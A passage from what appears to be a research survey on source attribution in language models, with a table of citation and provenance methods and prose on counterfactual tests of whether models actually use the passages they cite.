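|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory (source-aware training, Active Indexing) | Retrain without the cited document, then without another that states the same fact | Citation accuracy |
| Provider watermarks (WASA) | Retrain without one provider's text and compare the answers | Match between the watermark and the provider of the opening text |
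| Provider modules (FlexOlmo) | Remove a module and repeat the question | Worse news writing without the news module |
| Prototypes (PRISM) | Retrain without the traced passages, then without the same number of random ones | Removal of prototypes from a finished model, and influence estimates |
| Supplied documents (SelfCite and similar methods) | Change the cited passage, then an uncited one that agrees with it | SelfCite's deletion reward, and editing tests on other models |
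| Cited rationales (FARD) | Change a cited premise, then an uncited one | Answer accuracy, and attention to cited steps |

Researchers have made the most progress where removing a source requires no retraining. They have removed a whole module from FlexOlmo, but a drop in news writing performance is weak evidence about the source of a particular fact. During training, SelfCite tests how deleting the cited text affects the response, but its final evaluation measures whether the citations support the response. Abbas and colleagues changed every passage that contained the disputed number, so their test can distinguish use of the passages from use of memory, but it can't show whether the model used the passage it cited. Changing only the cited passage would test that more directly, although the other passages would then contradict it.

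Cited reasoning could be tested just as easily. In the problem about straw mats, premise f2 gives 30 orange straws, and step r1 halves that number to get 15 green ones. A researcher could change f2 to 40, leave the original question unchanged, and have the model continue. If the model wrote 20, it would have used the premise it cited, but if it still wrote 15, it would probably have taken the 30 from the question.
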